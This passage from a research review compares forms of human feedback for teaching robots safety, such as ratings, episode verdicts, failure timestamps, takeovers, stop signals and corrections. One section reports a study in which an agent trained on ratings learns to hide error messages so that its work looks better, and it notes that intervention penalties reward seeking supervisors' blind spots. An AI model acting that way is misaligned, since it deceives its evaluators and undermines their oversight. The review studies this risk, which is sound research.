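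The marks have drawbacks for safety. They all count equally, so dropping a tissue roll counts as much against the agent as dropping a knife. Raters also tend to judge only the current moment, which can make an agent short-sighted. For example, lifting a jammed peg away from the hole may look like a step backwards, and an agent often marked down for this may hesitate to do it even when it is the only way to finish. Abramson and colleagues add that a reward model of this kind is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters saw, so people have to keep marking new recordings as the agent changes.

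### Ranking many states at once

Reviewers can also save time by giving one answer about many moments. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the reviewer sees a map of the agent's recent behaviour. Each dot is a moment, similar moments are close together, and hovering over a dot shows its image. The reviewer draws loops around groups of moments that seem about equally good, then ranks the groups. Five groups of 20 moments contain ten pairs of groups, and each pair contains 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of moments, so a single ranking produces 4,000 comparisons. Many of these are redundant, so the real saving is much smaller.

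The researchers measured this saving in human time. They assumed that the alternative, comparing two moments at a time, would take three seconds per comparison.

| Simulated task | Comparing pairs, time to best result | Ranking groups, time to same result | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point with an arm | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 2.5 times |
| Balancing a cheetah on its head | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 7 times |

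On a third task, making a swimming robot curl up, both methods quickly reached the best possible result. In most of the experiments, a program stood in for the human reviewer, with timings taken from real people. The program made some mistakes when ranking groups but none in the pairwise comparisons, so the experiments if anything favoured pairwise comparison, the slower method. When a real person ranked the groups for two of the tasks, the agents did about as well as with the program, or better.

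The approach works better for common, visible differences than for rare dangers. A still image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving or how hard it is pressing. A dangerous moment may also be grouped with harmless ones that look similar and given the same rank. The simulated reviewer ignored very small groups, where a rare failure could easily appear.

### What an unsafe label leaves open

The quickest safety label is a single verdict on the whole episode, but the two possible verdicts convey very different amounts of information. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, express the difference mathematically. They divide the possible situations into cells and set O(z) to 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For the cells that an episode passes through,

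safe episode: Σ O(z) = 0

unsafe episode: Σ O(z) ≥ 1

Every situation in a safe episode was safe, but an unsafe episode shows only that at least one situation was unsafe. Chou and colleagues used this logic without a human reviewer, by inferring that the more efficient routes an expert had avoided were unsafe. The same logic applies when a person judges a recording.

Suppose a reviewer labels three runs of the peg task. The last column counts how many combinations of the four situations in the first run could be the unsafe ones.

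| Run | Situations | Verdict | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright approach, tilted peg, contact with the rim, hard push | Unsafe | 15 |
| 2 | Upright approach, insertion | Safe | 7 |
| 3 | Upright approach, tilted peg, contact with the rim, lift | Safe | 1 |

After the third run, only the hard push can be the unsafe step. But if the arm always pushed hard after touching the rim, there would be no run like the third, and no number of whole-episode verdicts could show whether the contact or the push was unsafe. A reviewer who marked every unsafe moment would have shown this from the first run alone.

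### Spreading verdicts over states

With enough episodes, an algorithm can resolve much of this ambiguity statistically. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) does this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which learns a cost function that classifies each state and action as safe or unsafe.

Between rounds of training, the reviewer watches whole episodes and then labels each segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the episode. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Over a long segment, this product becomes so small that training is unstable. For example, if the model gives each of 240 steps a 95% chance of being safe, the whole segment has about a one in 220,000 chance of being safe.

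RLSF avoids the product by copying the segment's label onto every step and training an ordinary classifier on the result. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for each situation approaches

P(safe) = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

where the two terms count how often the situation appears in segments with each label. The method treats a situation as unsafe if this probability is below one half. The next table applies the rule to invented counts.

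| Situation | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | P(safe) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright approach | 100 | 50 | 67% | Safe |
| Tilted peg | 30 | 50 | 38% | Unsafe |
| Hard push | 0 | 50 | 0% | Unsafe |

If only the hard push is dangerous, the method wrongly labels the tilted peg unsafe because it usually precedes a push. If the reviewer is always right, the method never labels an unsafe situation safe, because such a situation can't appear in a segment marked safe. The learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. This guarantee requires an attentive reviewer and labels for every situation the policy encounters. If reviewers overlook a danger in more than half of the segments that contain it, the classifier will label it safe.

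To save labelling time, RLSF shows the reviewer only episodes that contain enough new states. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts a state as new if its code hasn't appeared in any reviewed episode. Requests for feedback taper off without a preset schedule as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. In a comparison of selection methods, this rule used about 1,950 requests and outperformed both random selection and selection by the classifier's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000. However, if the state description leaves out something relevant to safety, such as force, the rule can treat a dangerous episode as familiar and never show it to the reviewer.

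Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF in simulation. For five tasks with one label per episode, the table compares RLSF with an algorithm given the true cost function.

| Task | Rule | RLSF's reward, relative to known cost | Violations with known cost | Violations with RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot driving in circles | Stay within a boundary | 80% | 0.40% of steps | 1.90% |
| Car driving in circles | Stay within a boundary | 65% | 0.84% | 0.54% |
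| Running cheetah | Speed limit | 76% | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Hopping robot | Speed limit | 83% | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Walking robot | Speed limit | 94% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

The known-cost figures come from the best of several runs, while those for RLSF are averages over six, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages RLSF. The RLSF agents were mostly safe but lost some reward, as expected from a cost function that classes too much behavior as unsafe. On the point robot's task, agents trained with two methods that imitate safe episodes and avoid unsafe ones broke the rule in 11% and 35% of steps, although every episode was labeled.

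A learned cost function can also be reused to train a different agent. Chirra and colleagues used the one from the point robot to train a four-legged robot on the same circling task, without any new labels. The four-legged robot broke the rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, though it earned about a quarter less reward.

The harder tasks needed a label for every step. In some, the robot touched small obstacles only briefly, so a label on a long segment wouldn't have shown which step was unsafe. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, and the classifier would have had no safe segments for comparison. Low-effort whole-episode labels thus work worst early in training and for brief contacts, both of which matter for safety. A script that knew the true rules supplied all the labels, so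 the experiments don't test how well the method works when humans make labeling errors.

### Marking when the failure began

Recent projects more often try to identify when an episode went wrong. This is rarely a single frame, so in the *FailPoint-X* benchmark (Li, Yan and colleagues, November 2026), an annotator marked an interval from the earliest frame at which the failure may have started to a frame by which it had certainly happened. For the jammed peg, the interval might run from second 13, when the tilt begins, to second 15, when the peg is on the rim.

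The failures came from a VLA that was carrying out simulated tasks such as putting books and mugs on a shelf. For each failure in the training set, the procedure was as follows:

1. Pick ten frames at random within the interval.
2. Restore the simulator to the exact physical state at each frame.
3. Have a person take over from there with a 3D mouse and finish the task, trying again from the same frame if they fail.

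Retrospective review separates the two jobs of a takeover. A person reviews logged episodes to determine when the policy needed help, then demonstrates what to do, without having waited for the failure to happen. One person did all the work, spending 5.4 hours annotating 629 failures (about 31 seconds each) and 14.0 hours in active control over 2,823 attempts (about 18 seconds each). These figures exclude other collection time, such as pauses between attempts.

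Li and colleagues then trained copies of the VLA on different data, each for the same number of updates. They tested each copy from normal starting positions and from the middle of failure intervals it hadn't trained on.

| Training data | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
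| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal parts recoveries and demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on recoveries raised the recovery rate by 29.4 percentage points over further training on demonstrations, but it cut success from normal starts by 30.0 points compared with the original policy. Part of this loss occurred because the person moved slowly with the 3D mouse and the policy copied this pace, so many runs reached the one-minute time limit. A policy trained mainly on recoveries may therefore also need demonstrations of ordinary work, although success from normal starts still fell considerably when training included both.

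The researchers also tried to learn from the failed episodes by penalising their endings. This version recovered in 53.5% of cases, too small a difference to establish a benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that an interval is the best place to start a takeover, because Li and colleagues didn't compare other starting points. They had only one annotator, so they couldn't measure whether people agree on the intervals.

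### Grading every half-second

Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, a set of open models that NVIDIA released in October 2026, use finer labels. Human annotators, and a model trained on their work, grade each half-second of a recording:

- Failure: the step causes a major task failure or something unsafe or destructive, or it leaves the task beyond rescue.
- Suboptimal: the step is hesitant, imprecise or wrong, but the robot can recover.
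- Normal: everything else.

The model can use later frames to grade an earlier step as a mistake, but it doesn't improve a step's grade because of a later recovery. It can therefore grade the slight tilt at second 13 as a mistake because the peg later hits the rim, even if the arm frees the peg at second 20. This rule suits safety because it keeps near misses in the data. To let the model see what follows each step, the system shows it 16 seconds of video at a time and discards its grades for the last four seconds, except at the end of an episode.

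The test set consisted of 40 episodes with two-armed robots, in which people had graded 4,861 half-second steps. *FLORA* found 53.3% of the failure steps. Among general-purpose models, the best found 11.7% and GPT-6 Astra found none. But *FLORA* also graded about 11% of the normal steps as failures. If 5% of steps were failures and the rest were normal, only about one in five of its failure grades would be right. At that accuracy, the model could point human reviewers to suspicious moments, but its grades alone would make a poor safety record.

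Whole episodes are easier to grade. On a separate set of 2,831 episodes that people had scored from 1 to 5, *FLORA*'s scores differed from theirs by 0.40 points on average. Leng and colleagues estimate that it costs $0.72 per hour of video to do a related job, describing each action in a recording, compared with $88.49 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a model could review every recording and people could check a selection.

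### Models that date the failure

Finding where an episode went wrong is easier for a model that has been told the episode failed. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the task instruction, the outcome, and a sheet of numbered frames from the robot's head camera. The sheet had one frame for each chunk of 50 simulator steps, and an episode had at most 14 or 24 chunks, depending on the task. The model's task was to identify the earliest chunk with a visible mistake.

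Human annotators marked when each of the same 200 simulated failures occurred. The model's choice matched theirs exactly in 56% of cases, was within one chunk in 80% and within two in 95%. On average, it was 0.14 chunks late.

These errors made little difference to the repaired policy. *FailPatch* changes the VLA's behaviour only from the failure onset onwards, where it learns to shift the VLA's internal state towards those of successful runs. The repaired policy succeeded in 60.5% of attempts with the model's onset labels and 61.0% with human labels, compared with 49.5% for the original policy. A cost function could need more accurate labels, because an onset labelled one chunk late marks up to 50 dangerous steps as safe.

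Having a date for the onset of failure matters more than how precise that date is. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues labeled each training instruction with whether the action had succeeded or failed. When every label in an episode gave the final outcome, the success rate fell to 40.75%, well below that of the original policy. When the labels changed from success to failure at the dated onset, the rate was 46.0%. Applying one verdict to every moment did harm here, unlike in RLSF. However, the training set had only 100 episodes per task, and the labels guided the policy's actions instead of a separate cost function.

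*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used timestamps of mistakes to train an alarm meant to sound before a failure. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated the time of each mistake from the whole video, then selected the frame from a slowed-down clip. If there was no obvious mistake, it selected the moment when a human operator would have taken over. This cost about one cent per failed episode.

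The alarm worked best when training excluded all footage after the failure. On simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, it caught 39.0% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. An alarm trained on complete failed episodes caught 21.6%. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that the alarm learns from the later footage what a failed episode looks like instead of what leads to one. Excluding that footage made less difference on an older set of tasks.

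They also checked how much their results depended on the recorded failure times by moving each failure one or two seconds later during testing. In the larger simulated benchmark, their alarm kept its rank among the methods compared. On a real robot, where it led by less than one point, a one-second shift put another method ahead. This test measures sensitivity to timing errors, but a model that is consistently wrong about when failures begin could still pass it.

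### Damage and untested alternatives

Reviewers see a recording only after the episode ends, so review can replace some of what a takeover teaches but can't prevent damage such as a snapped peg. This limitation matters little in a simulator, where all the agents in the DeepMind, RLSF and *FailPoint-X* experiments ran. A physical robot still needs a live supervisor, an automatic stop or a workspace in which failures do no harm. Reviewers also can't judge behaviour that the cameras and sensors missed.

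A reviewer also sees only what the robot did. They may believe that lifting the peg at second 15 would have freed it, but they can't confirm this from the recording. They can test it by restoring the state at that moment and trying the lift. In *FailPoint-X*, people who took over at the restored frames still failed in about 11% of attempts, so even a person in full control can't always rescue the task. A simulator can return every object to its exact position and speed. On a real table, someone can put the peg back at roughly the same angle, but they can't reproduce its exact contact with the rim or restore a broken peg or a spilled drink.

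## What safety information is lost without a takeover

When the supervisor takes hold of the arm at second 17, they keep the peg from snapping and add to the training data. Without the takeover, the policy may lose a training signal, the supervisor may lose the ability to prevent harm while the robot is still learning, or both. For example, a stop button can save the peg but doesn't show how to free it. A demonstration given later, from a restored simulator state, shows how to free the peg but comes too late to keep it from snapping.

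The training signal for safety has five parts: when the danger began, which action avoids it, how to recover, how severe the outcome would have been, and what it means when the supervisor gives no feedback. The table shows which parts each form of feedback can provide, whether or not current algorithms use them.

| Feedback | When danger began | Action that avoids it | How to recover | Severity | Meaning of silence |
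|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, for comparison | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Stop signal | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Evaluative rating | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Nudge | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Language correction | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Retrospective review | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Some entries are debatable. A stop does imply a safe action when stopping is always safe, but a frozen arm may still be pressing on the peg. The "yes" for review under timing holds only if the reviewer marks when the failure began, since a verdict on the whole episode doesn't show this. A reviewer can also suggest a better action, but that is a language correction, and nobody has tried it on the robot. Silence is least informative with ratings, because raters should also press a button for good behaviour, so a missing press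 could mean mild approval or neglect. If the system prompts for every rating, there is no voluntary silence to interpret.

Only a takeover provides a complete movement that the supervisor has tried on the real robot. A stop shows when a problem occurred at least as well as a takeover does, and a sentence from the supervisor conveys how severe the problem was better than a takeover does.

### Correcting for late takeovers

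The start of a takeover is a late marker of danger. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, correct for this delay when training a monitor for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. The monitor uses the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions to estimate both the robot's progress and the probability that it is making a mistake. The control system already records when an operator takes over. For the mistake signal, Sa and colleagues convert each takeover into labels as follows:

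- The period from 1.5 seconds before the takeover to 3 seconds after it starts counts as a mistake.
- The period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover is ambiguous, so training skips it.
- Everything else counts as good.

In the peg example, the takeover starts at second 17. The method would label seconds 15.5 to 20 as a mistake and discard seconds 12 to 15.5, which include the start of the tilt at second 13 and the contact with the rim at second 15. The monitor therefore wouldn't learn whether the tilt is fine or dangerous.

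Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, has no such gap, because it marks 15 steps as bad and every step before them as good. The arm takes ten actions a second, so the bad period would also start at second 15.5, and the first two and a half seconds of the tilt would be labelled good. A longer window would fix this case, but it would label normal behaviour as bad whenever the supervisor reacted quickly.

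Sa and colleagues compared a monitor trained only on mistakes people had marked by hand with one also trained on labels from takeovers. They tested both on 24 new episodes, setting the threshold so that 5% of good frames would trigger the alarm.

| | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator took over | 35% | 95% |
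| Median warning time | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The test labels also came from takeovers, so the precision figures measure agreement with the operators. A danger that no operator noticed would count as good behaviour. The researchers got similar results with a two-second shift but reported no test with unshifted labels, so the improvement is better evidence for takeover labels in general than for the delay correction.

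Since the mistake labels depend only on when each takeover began, presses of a stop button could supply the same timing.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

The timing of a correction can also help a robot infer what the supervisor wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who each watched a robot arm place 64 blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could correct it by pushing it.

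The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to reverse the prediction:

P(goal | time of correction) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)

Suppose the arm is heading for the blue hole and the person intervenes early. The chance of a correction at that moment might be 30% if they wanted the red hole, and 5% if they wanted the blue hole but the arm's aim was slightly off. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the timing alone raises the probability that they wanted the red hole from 50% to 86%.

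Adding the timing to the position and direction of the first push made the inferred goal more accurate, as long as the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the planned path. Timing didn't help once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful when the rest of the correction is missing, as with a stop signal. But a stop signal also lacks the first push, and timing alone did worse than timing and the push together.

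In a follow-up, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a more specific idea about the moments before a correction. They assumed that the robot's behaviour looks a little worse to the person at each step until they intervene:

V(step t) > V(step t + 1), for every step before the correction

V is how good the behaviour looks to the person. A neural network learns V from these comparisons, and a second network uses recent values of V to forecast when the next correction will come. In tuning runs, these forecasts were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds when V was learned from step-by-step comparisons of the person's correction with the robot's original plan. The step-by-step comparisons were better for inferring the goal. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for forecasting corrections and inferring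 the goal, including with people whose data the networks hadn't trained on.

This approach could warn of a coming intervention, but it only ranks moments and sets no boundary between acceptable and dangerous ones. It assumes that second 12 of the peg run looks worse than second 11, although both are safe. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot.

People can be late to give corrections. The follow-up kept only those from the first 90% of the planned path, which left 876 of the 3,585 in the dataset. Waiting mattered little in this task because a misplaced block does no damage. People might act sooner around a hot stove, so an adjustment for delay measured on one task may not suit another.

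### Acting before the mistake

Supervisors intervene late partly because they can't see what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that overlays the robot's planned movement on the operator's view of the workspace. The preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half-second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out.

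The policy keeps making plans during the takeover, and the system displays them without executing them. When a plan looks acceptable, the operator lets go. Each rejected plan forms a pair with the movement that the robot actually made from the same state. Training then minimises

−log σ( β · (error on the rejected plan − error on the corrected movement) )

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how sharply the two count as different. The "error" is how poorly the policy reproduces a movement, so training makes the corrected movement more likely than the rejected one.

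With five correction episodes per condition, this method raised average success on real manipulation tasks to 70.3% for one type of policy and 76.9% for a VLA. HG-DAgger, with ordinary corrections, reached 44.0% and 57.8%. The two methods differ in both the timing of the corrections and how the policy learns from them. Jiang and colleagues separated these effects in a further test of the first type of policy, starting with few demonstrations. The table averages their results over four tasks, with 25 attempts per task.

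| Training method | Ordinary corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the correction | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring the correction to the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early corrections made little difference to imitation and did slightly worse on towel folding. The large gain required both early corrections and the rejected plans. Mixing in ordinary corrections made the preference method collapse for unclear reasons, so it may be fragile in practice.

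Policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing was wrong. But the researchers counted these only in successful episodes, so they didn't test whether the policies could recover from a real error. A supervisor who always straightens the peg before it touches the rim never shows how to free it. Early intervention improves protection and teaches the policy how to avoid errors, but it removes examples of recovering from them. Imitation benefited from the mixture, which suggests that those examples are still useful.

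A preview of the agent's planned movement might also make a stop button more informative. The operator could reject a plan before it did any harm, and the rejected plan would serve as the worse example in a training pair. The better movement would still have to come from another source.

### How bad it would have been

A takeover usually prevents the outcome of the robot's action, so neither the supervisor nor the robot learns how bad it would have been. If a supervisor takes over while a robot is inserting a peg into a hole, for example, the peg might otherwise have snapped, or it might have gone in without help.

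A single intervention is only weak evidence that the stakes are high, because a person may also intervene when it takes little effort. In the jar example from Korkmaz and Bıyık, a person is quicker to protect a glass jar than a plastic one, but the same person might also protect the plastic jar because the controls are within easy reach.

Training methods often discard even this clue. Luo and colleagues' RLIF gives every intervention the same penalty, and Expert Intervention Learning puts every bad state on the wrong side of the same threshold. Spencer and colleagues describe how easily a policy can miss the difference between a safe path and a catastrophic one. When their car cut through the tip of a corner, the result was catastrophic for safety, but the features describing its path barely changed.

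The simplest remedy is to ask people to judge the harm. A supervisor can say "that could have broken the peg" or rate the harm from one to five, which conveys up to 2.3 bits. A reviewer can do the same afterwards and, if nobody intervened, can see the actual damage. When the outcome never happened, these judgements are still guesses, but in a simulator designers could check them by restoring the state just before the takeover and letting the original policy continue.

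### When silence means approval

Expert Intervention Learning treats silence as approval. It learns a score Q(s, a) for how undesirable action a is in state s, and trains the score to satisfy three rules:

- While the supervisor lets the robot work, Q(s, a) ≤ B, where B is a fixed threshold.
- Just before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action has a lower score than any alternative.

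The policy then chooses the action with the lowest score. If B is 0 and a gentle push currently scores 0.7, the push breaks the first rule by 0.7 when the supervisor doesn't react to it, and training lowers its score. The supervisor only has to consider the push good enough to leave alone, not ideal.

Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two rules are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy for staying out of bad states, even when the only input is an emergency stop. This is the strongest theoretical support for replacing takeovers with stops. But the proof assumes that the supervisor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. A reviewer of their 2020 conference paper objected that this assumption would probably fail with real people, who are inconsistent and can't pay constant attention.

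A later experiment tested an inconsistent supervisor in a car-racing game. A neural network decided when to intervene, but it often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states bad. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

A distracted supervisor causes a more one-sided error. Suppose 10% of the arm's actions are dangerous, and an attentive supervisor intervenes in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. When the supervisor stays silent, the probability that an action is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. If the supervisor looks away half the time, it falls only to 5.9%. An algorithm that assumes full attention would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of five, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

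Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE models the supervisor's decision to intervene, so it does not treat silence as certain approval. Besides the policy, it trains a second network to represent what the supervisor expects the robot to do. In a test with ten people supervising a robot arm inserting a block, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary classifier did. The participants had just watched three sample runs, so they had a fresh impression of the robot's abilities.

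A supervisor who trusts the robot too much wrongly predicts what it will do. Suppose lifting the jammed peg has a value of +1, pushing it has a value of −2, and the effort of intervening is 1. The robot is about to push. By MILE's formula, a supervisor who expects the push intervenes with probability Φ(1 + 2 − 1), or about 98%. A supervisor who thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot will lift expects an average value of 0.4 and intervenes with probability Φ(1 − 0.4 − 1), or about 34%.

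If the algorithm assumes that the second supervisor has accurate expectations of the robot, it will treat their frequent silence as evidence that pushing is acceptable. MILE could in principle learn that they expected a lift, but the same silence would also fit a supervisor who didn't mind the push. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume accurate expectations. Their formula also has no term for the supervisor looking away. A designer could multiply it by the probability that the supervisor was watching, but the system would have to estimate that probability separately, for instance from the supervisor's gaze.

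Wang and colleagues report from an earlier analysis of their experiment that people tended to correct a robot sooner when it seemed competent, and sometimes needlessly, so apparent competence doesn't always make people too passive. Needless interventions can make an agent too cautious. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a 2026 paper, an agent learning to land received interventions even for behaviour typical of an expert, and it responded by approaching the landing area more slowly than the expert had. Excessive caution is usually a safer error than learning to ignore danger, but it can also cause harm, for example in fast traffic.

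### Behaviour that only looks good

An attentive supervisor may also stay silent, or give a good rating, because they cannot see the problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when an agent learns from people who see only part of what it does.

In one example, a software agent has to install a program, and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the program, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

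As an invented example, suppose the installation works half the time. The person values a success at 6, no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −3 and a hidden failure at −4. When the log is empty, they think there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they value an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −1 |
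| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Training on this person's ratings would teach the agent to hide errors, even though showing them is better. With these numbers, showing errors earns a higher rating only if the person thinks an empty log has more than a 75% chance of concealing a failure. In a small simulation by Lang and colleagues, the agent switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

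In "deceptive inflation", the agent makes its work look better to the person than it is. In the opposite problem, "overjustification", the agent spends too much effort showing that it has done well, for instance by filling the log with details the person doesn't want. "When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that training on the ratings produces at least one of these problems if the policy that looks best isn't the best one and the best one doesn't look best, assuming that the same situation always looks the same to the person.

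Telling the algorithm what the person can't see only partly solves the problem. In four test cases where standard training chose the wrong action, an algorithm given the person's beliefs chose correctly in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, different values for the hidden events would have produced identical ratings, so collecting more ratings could not show which values were right.

The result is about ratings of a software agent, but the same incentive could arise with a robot. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the rim, an arm trained on ratings could learn to scrape where nobody can see it. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which evaluators misjudged how a simulated robot hand moved. Camera placement therefore affects which behaviour gets rewarded. At the sandwich station, Sa and colleagues found that the wrist camera's close-up showed a missed grasp several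 seconds before its effects were visible from above.

Takeovers avoid this problem only in part. A supervisor who grips a force-sensitive handle may feel contact that the camera misses, but a remote operator who relies on the same camera would miss it too. The training method also matters, because penalising the policy for each intervention gives it an incentive to seek out blind spots, whether the supervisor uses a controller or a stop button, while training it to copy the supervisor's movements does not.

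### Preventing harm during training

A reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' conference paper pointed out that the supervisor "serves both as a safety mechanism and an oracle". Measuring only the finished policy's performance leaves out the supervisor's safety role. Two training methods could produce equally good policies even if one broke 50 pegs during training.

Stops, nudges and spoken corrections can prevent some harm during the episode, but ratings and retrospective review can't.

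It therefore makes sense to decide separately who or what will provide the protection. If a limit on the arm's force could stop it from breaking a jammed peg, the supervisor might not need to watch, and a reviewer could mark the tilt later. But a reviewer can't undo an injury to a hand that reaches into the workspace, so someone has to be ready to stop the arm, or an automatic system has to detect the hand reliably.

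An alarm like the one at the sandwich station could replace some of the watching, but it gives little warning. Half of the warnings came no more than 2.4 seconds before an operator who was already watching took over. If a supervisor busy with other work needed five seconds to look up and understand the problem, they would act at least 2.6 seconds later than the watching operator in those cases. The alarm also missed 5% of the mistakes that operators caught. Like the learned Blocker that failed in Road Runner, it could miss kinds of danger that its training data never covered. Sa and colleagues use it only to advise the operator and haven't tested letting it stop the robot.

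## Direct comparisons and ways of combining the forms

No lower-effort form supplies all the safety information in a takeover, so a designer has to choose between forms or combine them. Two experiments described earlier compared a lower-effort form directly with takeovers. In one, nudges did better on two tasks that required careful contact. In the other, typed phrases improved one policy, while teleoperated corrections made a similar one worse. Studies that compare several forms at once mostly use simulated supervisors, and few measure human time.

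### Six kinds of feedback, with and without noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. A program that knew the true reward played the supervisor and gave six kinds of feedback:

- Rating: a score from 1 to 10 for a segment of up to 50 steps.
- Comparison: the better of two segments.
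- Demonstration: a segment by an expert policy.
- Correction: a better segment by the expert, starting from the same state as the agent's.
- Description: the average reward for a group of similar moments.
- Descriptive comparison: the better of two such groups.

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 items and then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert, but in other environments the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

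Metz and colleagues then added random errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. The reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Those trained on demonstrations were less accurate without noise, but noise changed them less. Moderate noise in the corrections sometimes improved the final agent, perhaps because it kept the reward model from concentrating on pairs of segments that were almost equally good.

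The advantage of descriptions may not hold when people give the feedback, because the program reported each group's average reward as a number, which a human supervisor doesn't have. A supervisor could more realistically rank groups of similar moments, as in the cluster-ranking method for recordings.

The researchers also matched the number of items rather than the time they would take. For an arm that takes ten actions a second, a 50-step segment lasts five seconds, so giving 10,000 demonstrations or watching 10,000 segments to rate them would take about 14 hours. The same number of comparisons would take about 28 hours because each one involves two segments. Corrections would also take about 28 hours if the supervisor first watched the agent's attempt.

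An accurate reward model also didn't reliably produce a good agent. Conversely, agents on a simulated humanoid came close to the expert's performance even though their learned rewards matched the true reward poorly. Such inaccuracy matters more for a cost function than for a reward meant only to make the robot walk, because a cost function must be accurate in dangerous states, including those that a good policy seldom visits. The final agent's performance is therefore a weak test of a cost function.

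Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for the running cheetah, but no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. Preliminary tests suggested that a selected subset works better than all six.

### Splitting six interactions three ways

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one reward model on three forms of feedback by turning each into comparisons between paths:

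- The robot should prefer a demonstrated path to slightly distorted copies of it.
- It should prefer a correction to the stretch of its own path that the person changed, and to distorted copies of the correction.
- When a person ranks several paths, it should prefer each path to those ranked lower.

The training objective is the sum of the errors on all these comparisons. Once the robot has learned the reward, it computes the best path directly, without trial and error near the person.

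In simulation, an arm carried a cup of coffee either close to a table or around a laptop. Every version of the method received six interactions. Two of each of the three forms gave better results than six of one form or three each of any two. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, but this may be because the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot learned anything, whereas each correction responded to what the robot had learned so far.

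Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four learning algorithms in varying order. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. An algorithm that imitates the person's actions and another that infers a reward from those actions each received six demonstrations. The fourth received two demonstrations and four preferences.

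The three-form method came closest to the ideal path on average in all three tasks, but its lead over the imitation algorithm was statistically significant only in the distance-keeping task. The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so the study doesn't show how much combining the forms of feedback contributed. Participants also didn't find the combination significantly easier to give.

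People using the two demonstration-based algorithms could have corrected part of a movement instead of demonstrating all of it. They kept demonstrating the whole movement because the robot was still far from doing the task after two full demonstrations. Short corrections save effort only once the robot's movement is already close to what the task requires.

### Why unlimited comparisons narrow the reward most

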